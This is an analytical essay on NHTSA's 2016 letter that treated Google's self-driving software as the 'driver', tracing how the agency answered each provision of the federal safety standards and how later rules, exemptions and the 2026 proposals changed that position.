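# NHTSA's 2016 letter treating Google's self-driving software as the driver

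## What Google asked for in 2015, and the rules that stood in its way

In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces federal safety standards for new motor vehicles, how those standards applied to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied on 4 February 2016. NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the car's self-driving system as its "driver", but held that Google still could not certify the car to most of the standards in question. Much of the correspondence concerned a one-sentence definition of "driver", written for cars with a person at the wheel, and how far an agency may reinterpret such a definition without formally changing it.

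### The federal standards and the ways past them

Every new car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules on brakes, lamps, mirrors, seat belts, crash protection and other features. NHTSA issues them under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the Safety Act). By law, each standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms, as NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) restates. The drafters had human drivers in mind, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) still describes the standards as designed mainly around such drivers.

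Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets every applicable standard, and no federal official approves it before it goes on sale. NHTSA tests vehicles afterwards, and can also investigate safety defects and pursue recalls. Its tests follow the test procedures written into each standard. According to NHTSA (2020), these procedures are meant to reproduce realistic driving conditions and to control the variables that could distort a result. The procedure for electronic stability control, which helps a car hold its course in a skid, specifies inputs as steering-wheel angles and speeds, so testers cannot follow it as written on a car without a steering wheel.

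A manufacturer whose design fits a standard badly can ask for an interpretation letter, in which the agency explains what an existing rule means. In the guide to its online file of these letters, NHTSA describes each one as the chief counsel's opinion on the facts of a single case, without the force of law. A letter can clarify a term but cannot make a substantive change to a rule or contradict its clear wording, a limit NHTSA repeats in its September 2016 fact sheet, *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*. To change the rule itself, the agency has to publish a proposal, take public comment and issue a final rule, a process called rulemaking that often takes several years.

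The remaining route is an exemption, which lets a manufacturer build vehicles that do not meet every standard. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds for one. Three of them (a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, or overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant car) allow up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years and can be renewed. The fourth, economic hardship, lasts three years but is open only to small manufacturers. Unlike an exemption, a favorable interpretation had no cap on vehicles and no expiry date, which helps explain why Google tried that route first.

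The obstacle for Google was the definition of "driver" that applies to all the standards. Section 571.3 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines the driver as the "occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control ...". The wording was the same in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). Google's car would have occupants and seats, but its steering control system would be part of the computer system and not in the passenger compartment, so no one could sit behind it. The computers that did the steering were not an occupant. Read literally, the definition left the car without a driver, so a requirement that some control be "operable by the driver" referred to no one.

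### The planned car

Google (2015) made its case in a 16-page letter dated 12 November and signed by Chris Urmson, director of its Self-Driving Car Project. Urmson (2016) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* that he had led the project's technical development since 2009. He said he had earlier been technology director of the team that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a government-sponsored race for driverless vehicles.

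The letter concerned vehicles that NHTSA's May 2013 policy statement had classed as "Level 4", then the highest level on its scale. A Level 4 vehicle performs all safety-critical driving functions and monitors the road for an entire trip. A person may enter a destination but need not be available to take over, and the car may travel empty. Google called the computers, software and sensors that would drive the car the self-driving system (SDS). Lidars (laser range-finders), radars, cameras and positioning systems would send data to a set of computers under one master computer, which would command the engine, steering and brakes. The system would also run the lamps and wipers. If it failed, backup features would bring the car to a safe stop.

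The car would drive only on roads that Google had mapped in detail, and Google wrote that there was "no risk" of its operating anywhere else. Google expected the SDS to handle things missing from the map, such as new construction zones and emergency vehicles. Google considered the technical details commercially sensitive and offered to supply them in confidence, so the letter itself gave the agency only a description of the car to reason from.

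Google could cite more than a million miles driven in autonomous mode without a crash caused by a failure of the system, and simulations equal to over three million miles a day. In the previous year it had also built 50 low-speed prototypes that could run without a human driver. These complied with FMVSS No. 500, the standard for low-speed vehicles. That standard sets far fewer requirements than an ordinary passenger car must meet, so the prototypes had not raised the questions that the new car did. Google (2016), in its monthly report for January, gave a total of 1,419,672 autonomous miles and said that 33 prototypes and 22 Lexus SUVs were then driving themselves on public streets.

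The same report defines autonomous mode as driving in which the test drivers "are not touching the manual controls". The mileage came from cars with controls and people trained to use them, and a crash that a test driver averted would not appear in Google's count. The figures are decent evidence that the software could drive, but much weaker evidence about a car in which nobody could take over.

### Two readings of "driver", and a separate one for the driver's seat

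Google offered NHTSA two ways to read the word "driver". Under the first, a provision that mentions a driver would not apply to a car without a human driver. In support, Google cited a 2007 letter to Toyota in which the agency had limited certain seat tests to conditions in which a person would occupy the seat. It also cited standards that waive a requirement when the test is physically impossible, such as when rear seats are too small for the prescribed dummy. Google promised that its self-driving system (SDS) would achieve the safety purpose of any provision that did not apply.

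Under the other reading, "driver" and "operator" mean whatever works the vehicle's controls, which in this car would be the SDS. If a standard requires an indicator to be visible to the driver, the SDS has to receive that information. If it requires a headlamp switch to be operable by the driver, the SDS has to be able to operate the headlamps. This is the more modest of the two requests because the manufacturer still has a requirement to meet. Google adopted this reading in an attachment with 21 entries, covering provisions on gear displays, hazard lights, throttles, stability control and brakes.

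A second attachment, with 30 entries, dealt with standards that mention the driver only to identify a place in the car. One puts the tire-information placard on the "driver's side" pillar, another has the tester measure the sill of the driver's door, and another requires a warning sound when the door nearest the driver's seat opens with the key in the starting system. Because software doesn't sit anywhere in the car, Google wanted the driver's position in these provisions to mean the left front seat, where a driver would sit in a conventional American car.

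So the split mostly depends on whether "driver" in a provision refers to who acts or to the part of the car the rule is about. Dashboard warning lights, which the standards call telltales, do not fit that pattern. Google wrote that the SDS would receive this information electronically and that passengers did not need it while the car was moving. It still planned to install the required telltales, and asked NHTSA to treat the occupant of the left front seat as the driver who must be able to see them. In FMVSS No. 101, on controls and displays, "driver" would then have meant the SDS in one paragraph and a passenger in the next. This reading had a practical advantage, because an inspector can sit in a seat and check whether a light is visible from it. NHTSA, summarizing the request, observed that Google's readings would let it certify the car "without having to change the design in ways that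 Google finds problematic".

Not all of Google's choices made its task easier. Because neither front seat had a steering wheel, the company proposed treating both as passenger seats in crash tests, and therefore applying the rules that protect children from airbag injuries to both sides. In return, it asked NHTSA to confirm that a test for drivers sitting too close to the airbag would not apply, since testers cannot position the test dummy without a wheel.

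### The four priorities

Urmson's letter ranged over many provisions but marked four issues as urgent.

| Issue | What the standard required | What Google asked NHTSA to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Service brakes (FMVSS No. 135) | Activation by a foot control | No pedal; the SDS applies the brakes |
| Turn signals (FMVSS No. 108) | Cancellation by the turning of the steering wheel, and also by a manual control | Cancellation by the SDS alone |
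| Controls and displays (FMVSS No. 101) | Controls that the belted driver can operate; telltales that the belted driver can see | Controls operable only by the SDS; telltales visible from the left front seat |
| Headlamp beams (FMVSS No. 108) | A means of switching beams by a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot | No switch for occupants; the SDS selects the beam |

Google had its best evidence on the brake pedal, because NHTSA had already criticized the rule. In a 2001 regulation on modifying cars for people with disabilities, the agency wrote that it had included the foot control for international harmonization, not because of any engineering need, and called the requirement "overly restrictive". Google quoted both remarks. It read the rule as specifying where the brake control goes in a car that a person drives, not as requiring a pedal in every car, and it accepted all of the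 standard's performance requirements, including stopping distances. It also pointed out that NHTSA was promoting automatic emergency braking, which works with no foot on the pedal. That comparison supports Google's case less than it wanted, because a car with emergency braking still has the foot control that the standard calls for.

The 2001 regulation also helped with turn signals, since it allows a workshop to remove the turn-signal control from a car modified for driving without a steering wheel. In a supplement of 11 January 2016, Google explained that its signals would cancel according to the position of the steering rack, the part that a conventional steering wheel moves. This was a good answer to the part of the rule about steering-wheel rotation. The rule also called for a manual control, which Google said would be dangerous.

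Outside the four priorities, Google asked for similar treatment of mirrors and rear-view cameras, with the SDS getting sensor data at least equivalent to the driver's view. It asked the same for the interlock that keeps a car in "park" until the brake is pressed, and for the stability-control test, in which the SDS would supply the steering inputs.

### The override argument and the precedents

Google could have avoided most of these problems by putting a wheel and pedals in the car, but it refused for safety reasons. An occupant might press the brake, deliberately or by accident, contrary to a decision the SDS had already made. Switching off the headlamps, cancelling a signal or pulling at the wheel might endanger the people inside and other road users. According to the letter, human drivers also get distracted, brake too hard or too softly and sometimes hit the wrong pedal.

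The danger is plausible, but Google supplied no incident, test or simulation to show how large it was or how it compared with the danger of having no way to intervene when the system errs. Google's first test cars had depended on staff who could take over. NHTSA also attributed the legal difficulty to Google's decision to remove the controls, not to Level 4 automation itself.

Google's other main argument was that NHTSA had interpreted old wording flexibly to allow new technology before. FMVSS No. 102 required that an engine's starter not work whenever the shift lever was in a forward or reverse drive position. Toyota's hybrid, which shuts its gasoline engine off and restarts it as needed, broke that rule every time the engine restarted in "drive". In October 1999 NHTSA acknowledged the conflict to Toyota but approved the design anyway. The rule was meant to stop a parked car from lurching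 when someone starts it, and the hybrid would not turn on unless it was in "park". Until it could amend the standard, the agency would read it as covering only "driver activation" of the starter. NHTSA dealt with a similar Honda system in January 2001 and wrote the more flexible reading into the standard in 2005.

The older precedent concerned a card that unlocked a car electronically and let its owner start the engine with a button. In January 1997 NHTSA found that the system complied with the theft-protection standard, FMVSS No. 114. The provision on the warning that sounds when a driver leaves the key behind was clearly not written with such cards in mind, and the agency said it would have to apply the provision "as best we can".

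The Toyota letter helps Google more than the card letter does, because in it NHTSA rejected a result that the literal text required. The card was an easier case because the standard's definition of a key already included "any other device" made to operate the lock. Neither letter goes as far as Google needed. NHTSA gave Toyota relief by narrowing a prohibition to its purpose, whereas Google wanted to leave out equipment that the standards expressly required. Both earlier cars also had a human driver, and NHTSA allowed the hybrid by reading the word "driver" into a sentence that did not contain it.

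In a footnote, Google acknowledged that the readings it wanted would also apply to any other company's driverless car on identical or quite similar facts, including cars from firms less careful than Google believed itself to be. It doubted that any manufacturer would put such a car on public roads without extensive testing. If one did and the car could not drive properly, the manufacturer would have to recall it to remedy a safety defect. Google said every NHTSA interpretation carries the same risk. But a recall comes after the cars are on the road, and because manufacturers certify their own cars, the standards are the main federal check before that point. A mistake in these readings would also affect the system that does all of the driving, rather than a single component, as a wrong reading of a rule about starters would.

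## What NHTSA granted and what it refused

In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA accepted Google's main point about the word "driver" within a few paragraphs. Most of the rest of the letter, including two long tables, deals with the questions this left unsettled.

### From "whoever" to "whatever"

Hemmersbaugh reasoned that nobody in Google's car could meet the existing definition of a driver. Even a passenger who located the steering control system and sat right behind it, as the definition requires, could not drive the car. He concluded that it was "more reasonable to identify the 'driver' as whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving, which in this car meant the SDS. He also described a trend toward computer-driven vehicles that began with antilock brakes, stability control and air bags. That trend adds little to his argument, because those systems assist or protect a human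 driver rather than replace one.

NHTSA's reasoning has a gap, because showing that no occupant meets the definition does not show that something else does. NHTSA also accepted in the same letter that an interpretation cannot contradict clear wording, yet it described the focus of the definition as "essentially, the entity that controls steering", which keeps the part about steering and drops the part about sitting in the car. The best defense of this reading is that a literal one would leave dozens of provisions referring to nobody. NHTSA seems to have seen the difficulty, because it said it would consider updating the definition and later in the letter referred to the need to amend it.

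NHTSA did not adopt Google's other suggestion, that provisions mentioning a driver do not apply to a car without a human driver. It said that some of these provisions might be unnecessary for safety in such a car, but that Google had not yet shown this.

NHTSA wrote that naming the SDS as the driver "does not end the inquiry or determine the result". The car still had to satisfy the wording of each standard. NHTSA also needed "a test procedure or other means of verifying such compliance" before it could interpret a standard as allowing Google to certify compliance. This verification condition determined the outcome of more of Google's requests in 2016 than any other factor, though NHTSA abandoned it in 2020.

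NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) later divided most of the obstacles in the crash-avoidance standards into rules that require a manual control, tests that use one, and terms such as "driver" that assume a human. The 2016 interpretation dealt with the terms, but it could not remove a requirement for a pedal or change a test.

### Provisions that Google could meet

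The reading worked best for FMVSS No. 207, the standard on seats, which requires "an occupant seat for the driver". Software does not need a seat, so Google did not have to provide a driver's seat. NHTSA still recommended treating every seat as an occupant seat subject to the standard. Google had listed this provision among those in which "driver" should mean the person in the left front seat, so the agency's reading gave Google slightly more freedom than it had requested.

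NHTSA treated only one other provision in the tables this way, and less firmly. The provision bars a brake lamp mounted high inside the car from casting reflections on the rear window that the driver might see. NHTSA wrote that Google may be able to certify that the design minimizes reflections into the SDS's "eyes", and suggested protecting human occupants from the glare as well. It raised no objection about testing, though measuring the glare that sensors receive does not look any easier than checking whether software has received a warning, which NHTSA held it could not do.

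Where a standard uses the driver to mark a place in the car, NHTSA mostly relied on custom. FMVSS No. 110 requires a placard with tire information on the driver's side B-pillar, the post behind the front door. By custom this is the left side of the car as seen from behind, so Google could put the placard there. NHTSA treated the pillars in FMVSS No. 201, on impacts with the car's interior, and the front and rear side doors in FMVSS No. 206, on door locks and latches, the same way. This came close to what Google had asked for, although NHTSA never called the person in the left front seat a driver. NHTSA (2026) has since proposed adding the left-side rule for placards to the standard for automated cars without manual controls.

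Custom did not help Google with every standard. FMVSS No. 104, on windshield wipers, bases measurements on a line through the center of the driver's seating position. This concerns location as much as the position of a pillar does, but NHTSA answered that the SDS has no seating position and that Google could not certify to the provision as written. The letter does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that a padded pillar protects whoever sits next to it, whereas wipers matter only if someone has to see out. NHTSA questioned whether a car that no human can drive "even needs windshield wipers". In March 2026 NHTSA proposed relieving such cars of the requirements for windshield wiping and defrosting, on the ground that these systems do not meet the same safety need in them.

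One provision of FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard, lets a manufacturer either warn the driver of worn brake linings or provide a way to inspect them from outside or underneath the car. Google could choose the inspection option regardless of how NHTSA interpreted "driver."

### Provisions blocked by their wording

Under the same brake standard, service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA agreed to treat the SDS as the driver for this provision and acknowledged Google's assurance that the car would meet every performance requirement. But it said that the SDS has "neither feet nor hands", and that an ability to pass the braking tests could not "overcome the plain language" of the rule. Google would need an exemption until NHTSA amended the rule.

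In this part of the letter, NHTSA did not mention Google's strongest evidence, which was the agency's own 2001 criticism of the pedal requirement. It did not strictly have to, because a poor rule is a reason for rulemaking, and NHTSA's position was that an interpretation has limits even when the result "might be sound policy". It kept to this position while admitting that rulemaking can be too slow to be the first response to fast-changing technology.

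The foot-control requirement is also the clearest example of an obstacle that did not depend on testing. When NHTSA (2020) withdrew the verification condition, it said that a manufacturer still could not certify a car without a brake pedal, because the car would fail a substantive requirement.

By 2019 NHTSA had given more reasons for requiring a brake pedal than it had in 2001. A foot brake lets a driver slow down while keeping the best control of the steering, and it is where every driver expects it to be. Without power brakes, a foot can also apply more force than a hand. These reasons all concern human drivers, and the agency noted that some had become less relevant. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the change NHTSA proposed in June 2026. The foot-control rule would apply only to vehicles with manually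 operated driving controls. In other vehicles, on-board systems would have to activate the brakes. The stopping-distance requirements would stay the same.

NHTSA gave Google a mixed answer on the lighting standard, FMVSS No. 108. The standard refers to the steering wheel in its rule for cancelling turn signals, but NHTSA agreed that using the position of the steering rack instead appeared to be what it would have intended if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the rule. The standard also requires a manual control, for which Google offered no substitute, and NHTSA wrote that it could not resolve this through interpretation alone.

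NHTSA refused Google's request on the headlamp beam rule, which refers to a movement of the "driver's hand or foot", for much the same reason. It pointed to a separate provision on semi-automatic beam switching, but Google had not asked about that provision, and the agency did not know enough about the design to say whether it would comply.

Small differences in wording could therefore matter a great deal. FMVSS No. 114 requires the service brake "to be depressed" before a car can leave "park", but does not say what must press it, so NHTSA agreed that the standard did not necessarily require a human foot. The agency still wanted more information about how the SDS applied the brake, and expected to need new performance standards and tests.

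NHTSA did acknowledge, as Google had sought, that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. In the Reuters report *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future*, Shepardson and Lienert (2016) called the letter the most comprehensive map yet of the legal obstacles to fully autonomous vehicles and reported that NHTSA would have to rewrite rules requiring steering wheels and brake pedals. They were right about the pedal but oversimplified the steering wheel requirement, which arose indirectly from other provisions, such as the stability control test.

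### Agreement without a way to check

FMVSS No. 101 requires a car's controls to be operable by the driver. NHTSA agreed that the SDS was the driver for this purpose and that passengers did not need access to the controls. But it had "no defined way at this time" of confirming that the SDS could operate them, so it could not conclude that the car complied. It would first have to decide, through rulemaking, what "operable by" means when the driver is software.

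The same problem arose with FMVSS No. 111, which requires mirrors and a camera image that give the driver a specified view behind the car. NHTSA accepted that the view could go to the SDS instead, but the test depends on the position of the driver's eyes, and the SDS has no eyes. The agency wanted criteria for deciding whether the sensors gave the SDS as much information as compliant mirrors give a human driver. It noted, for example, that a camera on the bumper may have a different field of view from a mirror inside the car. One answer is to test whether the vehicle detects objects behind it. Sidley also reported that NHTSA's rulemaking agenda included an item that would require automated vehicles without human drivers to detect the test cylinders placed behind them.

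The new reading of "driver" changed the meaning of one earlier interpretation, on hazard lights. The lighting standard defines the hazard-light switch as a "driver controlled device", and NHTSA had taken this to prohibit flashing that the driver did not initiate. Once the SDS counted as the driver, the prohibition no longer covered flashing that the SDS started. NHTSA saw no inconsistency with its earlier view, but it wanted to discuss with Google when the SDS would use the lights.

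### The price of a consistent driver

Google wanted NHTSA to treat the software as the driver under the rules for controls, but the person in the left front seat as the driver under the rules for telltales (dashboard indicator and warning lights). NHTSA refused to switch drivers between rules. The person in that seat had no means of steering and so could not be the driver. Telltales therefore had to be "visible" to the self-driving system, which would receive the information electronically, and NHTSA could not verify that the system had received it.

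This was a setback for Google because it affected warnings about the brakes, tire pressure, stability control and several other systems, all of which Google had been willing to display to a passenger. NHTSA agreed that Google could still place telltales where the left front occupant would see them, and suggested another position if people were more likely to sit elsewhere. But these telltales would be voluntary and would not establish compliance.

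NHTSA argued that Google's reading would not have helped in most cases because the agency would still need new standards and tests. That may be true of some provisions, but it is not convincing for telltales. An inspector can sit in the left front seat and see whether a light is visible, and NHTSA did not explain why this would be inadequate. In its 2019 notice, NHTSA confusingly described one of the two tables as listing standards for which it could treat the left front occupant as the driver, although it had declined to do so.

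Since then the agency has moved part of the way toward Google's position. According to Sidley, the June 2026 brake proposal would require the brake telltale in a car without manual controls to be visible from every seat, so that passengers can decide whether and how to use the vehicle. This human-centered rule is stricter than Google's proposal, which required visibility from only one seat. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed exempting such cars entirely from the requirement to display gear positions, which the 2016 letter had assigned to the SDS.

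### The count

In the letter, NHTSA responds row by row to the two tables Google attached. Table A covers the provisions Google assigned to the SDS, and Table B mostly covers those it assigned to the left front occupant. The answers divide roughly as follows.

| NHTSA's answer | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Google could certify because the SDS is the driver | 0 | 2 |
| Google could certify by following left-side custom | 0 | 10 |
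| Google could certify by another option in the rule | 0 | 1 |
| SDS accepted as driver, but compliance unverifiable | 13 | 11 |
| Provision probably needs amendment | 5 | 5 |
| Wording rules out the design | 1 | 0 |
| Request unclear, or more information needed | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 30 |

Google thus had a route to certification in 13 of 51 rows, all of them in Table B. Table A also contains 13 agreements, most of which simply state that the SDS is the driver. But NHTSA wrote above the table that it could not verify compliance with these provisions and so could not interpret the car as meeting them.

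The count is only a rough measure of how Google fared. Nine rows in Table A concern definitions or statements of scope, which are not themselves requirements a car can pass or fail, and ten of the 13 favorable answers mainly establish which side of the car is the left. Google's four priorities are a better measure. NHTSA accepted the SDS as the driver for all four, but Google still could not certify the car on any of them. The wording of the standards blocked the brake pedal, turn-signal and headlamp requests, and the lack of a test blocked the request on controls and displays.

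NHTSA did not answer Google's crash-test questions about treating both front seats as passenger seats and omitting the airbag test for drivers who sit too close.

Clarence Ditlow, then head of the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, told Shepardson and Lienert that a separate rule for driverless vehicles would be better than rewriting all the standards and might take less time. NHTSA has instead gone through the standards one by one. According to Sidley, NHTSA had not proposed changes to those on lamps, rear visibility, or controls and displays by the end of June 2026, more than ten years after the letter.

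### Safety doubts and limits

NHTSA did not accept Google's argument that leaving out the controls would make the car safer. In five footnotes, it suggested that Google reconsider its view that certain equipment "may never be needed in any circumstance" and that leaving it out carries no risk of harm. Two concern the brake pedal. The other three cover the controls listed in FMVSS No. 101; the steering wheel and occupants' control of lights and signals; and rear-visibility equipment.

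The agency gave no crash data or analysis to support these doubts, just as Google had given none for the danger of passengers overriding the system. Still, the question in the footnotes is a real one, and later work has supported at least one of the doubts. In 2019 NHTSA noted that people in a parked car use the outside mirrors to check whether it is safe to get out, a benefit that does not depend on who drives. The question about the pedal is still open, and Sidley notes that in the 2026 brake proposal NHTSA was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell an automated vehicle to stop.

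Some of the agency's advice went beyond the existing rules. The seat-belt standard required a warning system only for the driver's belt, but in a car without a human driver people might sit anywhere. NHTSA therefore recommended an audible warning whenever the car was ready to move and anyone in it was unbelted. It also recommended a warning if any door was open at that point, not just the one nearest the driver's seat. It did not know enough about the design to judge whether leaving the door locks entirely to the SDS would be safe. The advice was not binding, but it shows that removing the human driver could mean adding equipment as well as removing it.

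NHTSA limited its interpretations to the facts in Google's letter and reserved the right to change or revoke them if new facts emerged. It invited Google to send more information, which might let the agency expand some of its answers, and to petition for exemptions by showing an equivalent level of safety. Google had expected the interpretations to cover similar cars from other companies, but NHTSA said only that they did not apply to other facts and circumstances. A manufacturer could not assume that its software was the driver if its car differed from Google's, for instance by having a steering wheel that an occupant could use.

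## Whether a car can be certified if the regulator cannot test it

In 24 of the 51 rows of its 2016 answer, NHTSA accepted Google's software as the driver but still refused certification because it could not verify that the car complied. Under its 2016 position, a manufacturer could not declare that a vehicle met a federal standard if the government could not run the standard's test on it. NHTSA reversed this position on 21 December 2020, allowing such certification provided that the vehicle complies and the manufacturer has taken reasonable care in certifying it.

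### The case for requiring a test

NHTSA gave few reasons for the verification condition in 2016, and in its 2020 notice it criticized its own letter for imposing the condition "without substantive discussion". There is a good argument for the condition, though. NHTSA checks cars only after they go on sale, by buying new ones and having independent laboratories test them. Even in 2020 the agency called this testing a "backbone" of its enforcement. If no laboratory can run the test, the public has little more than the manufacturer's word that the car complies.

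The Safety Act's requirement that standards be objective is another reason to doubt that a car can be certified if the regulator cannot test it. In Chrysler v. Department of Transportation (1972), a federal appeals court said that objective measurements, not subjective judgments, should determine whether a vehicle complies. Estimating how a car would perform in a test it cannot take requires much more judgment than reading an instrument. Some standards also define the required performance in terms of the test, so without the test it can be unclear what the manufacturer is certifying.

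### Why NHTSA withdrew the condition

Jonathan Morrison, then NHTSA's chief counsel and now its administrator, signed the 2020 notice. It rescinded the verification condition but did not change the interpretation of "driver".

NHTSA relied mainly on the text of the Safety Act. The Act requires a manufacturer to build a car that complies and then certify that it does. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. The Act does not make certification depend on whether NHTSA can check it. It also defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, and NHTSA argued that test procedures are steps its staff take to set up a measurement, not performance. On this view, the 2016 condition had in effect required manufacturers to install steering wheels for testers' convenience, although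 NHTSA had never adopted such a requirement through rulemaking.

NHTSA also pointed out that since the early 1970s it had told manufacturers that the agency must judge a car by the test procedures whenever it can run them, but that manufacturers did not have to follow them and could rely on other tests, computer simulation or engineering analysis. In the 2016 letter, NHTSA departed from this policy without acknowledging the change. Citing the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox*, NHTSA said that an agency changing its position should show that it knows it is doing so, and should consider those who relied on the old one.

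The statutory argument is strong, but the historical one is weaker than NHTSA suggested. The earlier letters generally dealt with vehicles the agency could test. They let a manufacturer choose its own methods as long as the vehicle would pass NHTSA's official procedure. NHTSA acknowledged this and called Google's request novel, so the 2016 letter arguably filled a gap in the policy rather than reversing it. The notice also makes the 2016 condition look stricter than its wording. NHTSA had asked for a test procedure "or other means" of verification, which left room for some of the alternatives it described in 2020.

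Still, the condition had worked badly in practice, mostly holding back the companies that took it seriously. According to NHTSA, some manufacturers went on certifying vehicles that could not undergo the exact tests, while others felt they could not certify them.

### The steering machine and the brake pedal

NHTSA illustrated the change with FMVSS No. 126, the stability-control standard. It sets requirements for the car's rotation and sideways movement during a maneuver called "sine with dwell", in which a machine turns the steering wheel in a precise, programmed pattern.

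In NHTSA's 2016 view, the maker of a car without a steering wheel needed an exemption, even if the same stability system had passed on an otherwise identical car with a steering wheel. The maker can certify the car under the agency's 2020 view if it has reasonable evidence that the system performs as required. NHTSA suggested simulation, a test that controls the car in some other way, or a different maneuver that demonstrates the same stability. Google had proposed something close to this in 2015, when it offered to have its self-driving system supply the steering inputs.

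The brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, ruled out a car without a brake pedal because it requires a foot control, separately from its test procedures. NHTSA added that without that requirement, a manufacturer could leave the pedal out, even though the standard's road tests involve pressing it with measured force. So a manufacturer may omit equipment that is needed only for a test.

This distinction is clear for stability control and brakes, but it doesn't settle every case from 2016. A manufacturer can compare a simulation with the numerical limits in FMVSS No. 126. But NHTSA had yet to decide what "operable by" the driver means in FMVSS No. 101 when the driver is software, and a manufacturer cannot resolve that by exercising reasonable care. In the notice, NHTSA did not revisit its 2016 tables, so it is unclear how many of the 24 rows a manufacturer could now certify.

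### Enforcing a standard without its test

NHTSA accepted that the change would make the standards harder to enforce for some cars and listed what it could do instead. It can ask a manufacturer for the data behind its certificate, repeat the manufacturer's own tests, or apply its own engineering judgment. It can also run the parts of a test procedure that still work, much as testers under the side-impact standard already leave out the rear dummy when the back seat is too small for it. Inspection can reveal some failures, such as a missing warning light.

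NHTSA can also treat a car as defective. FMVSS No. 302 limits how fast interior materials may burn, and its test calls for a sample big enough to fit a metal frame. If a car contained no piece that large, but the material caught fire immediately when NHTSA examined it, the agency said it could still seek a recall. Reasonable care may protect a manufacturer from civil penalties, but the manufacturer must still recall a noncompliant car and fix it free of charge.

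These powers are substantial, but they address only part of the argument for the 2016 condition. Most of them start from the manufacturer's own evidence, which a company may have good reason to keep confidential. They also give manufacturers less warning of how NHTSA will judge them. NHTSA replied that companies choose unusual designs knowing that the agency will probably have to adapt its tests.

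The notice changed NHTSA's position immediately, although the agency invited comments until 20 January 2021 and promised a public response to major concerns. Because the notice is an interpretation, a later chief counsel could reverse it without rulemaking, as Morrison reversed part of the 2016 letter. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, opened in September 2026, follows the notice's approach by examining the basis for a certificate.

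### Exemptions and self-certified cars

The problem had come up before the notice. In February 2020 NHTSA granted Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles, a temporary exemption for a low-speed vehicle. The vehicle had an automated driving system (ADS), the current term for what Google called an SDS. Nuro had asked for relief from parts of the rear visibility test procedures, among other things. NHTSA promised at the time to clarify how such procedures applied to manufacturers, and the December notice reduced the need for such exemptions.

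Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, certified its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA investigated the certification and resolved the matter in August 2025 by granting an exemption, without ruling that the certification was valid. Federal law allows exemptions for purposes such as research and demonstrations, but until a policy change in April 2025, NHTSA offered them only for imported vehicles. From 2016 through 2025, it issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles. Zoox's was the first demonstration exemption for automated vehicles built in the United States.

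A demonstration exemption does not cover ordinary commercial service. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026. By then NHTSA had made its general exemptions more flexible for automated vehicles. It can now issue an initial operating authorization and revise it as the technology changes, instead of fixing every condition for a vehicle's lifetime.

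In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a more ambitious plan, a voluntary program called AV STEP, but withdrew it in June 2026. Companies would have reported and disclosed information in return for possible exemptions, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. Industry groups objected to the burden, and NHTSA concluded that few companies would take part.

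Tesla's Cybercab is a later and harder case for self-certification. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of the cars on 3 September 2026, having told NHTSA that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the notice opening the investigation, notes that the cars lack permanently attached conventional controls, including a brake pedal, steering wheel and mirrors. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on a view that certain standards are "inapplicable" to the car.

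The 2020 notice helps Tesla with some standards but not others. It lets a manufacturer certify a car that NHTSA cannot put through the stability test. But NHTSA also wrote that its new position did not make any standard inapplicable to automated vehicles, and it used the brake pedal as its example of a part that a manufacturer could not leave out. So on NHTSA's stated view, a car with no foot control and no exemption does not comply. Tesla may have an answer, but it has not made one public. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that the company had replied to the agency's 21 questions and that the public version of its reply contained no information.

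### The 2022 rule and the 2026 proposals

NHTSA has meanwhile been rewriting the standards. It began with crash protection, where it had left Google's questions unanswered. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a March 2022 final rule that amended 13 standards, most heavily the one on seat belts, airbags and frontal crashes. The rule also excluded vehicles that carry no people from occupant-protection requirements.

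The most useful result for later rules was the definition of "manually operated driving controls" as controls that an occupant can use to steer the car or manage its speed continuously, and that are within an occupant's reach whether or not anyone is using them. NHTSA can therefore sort cars by their equipment without deciding who or what is driving. A car with a steering wheel stays subject to all the existing requirements even when software drives it.

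The 2026 proposals rely on this definition. They cover several of the provisions that Google raised in 2015.

| Standard | Google's request in 2015 | NHTSA's answer in 2016 | NHTSA's proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102, gear display | Treat the SDS as the driver who needs the information | Accepted the SDS as the driver, but could not verify compliance | No display required without manual controls |
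| Nos. 103 and 104, windshield defrosting and wiping | For No. 104, measure from the left front seat | Refused, because the SDS has no seating position | Neither standard applies without manual controls |
| No. 110, tire placard | Treat the left side as the driver's side | Agreed, by custom | Placard goes on the left if there is no driver's side |
| No. 135, brakes | Let the SDS brake without a pedal | Refused, because the rule requires a foot control | On-board systems apply the brakes; same stopping distances |
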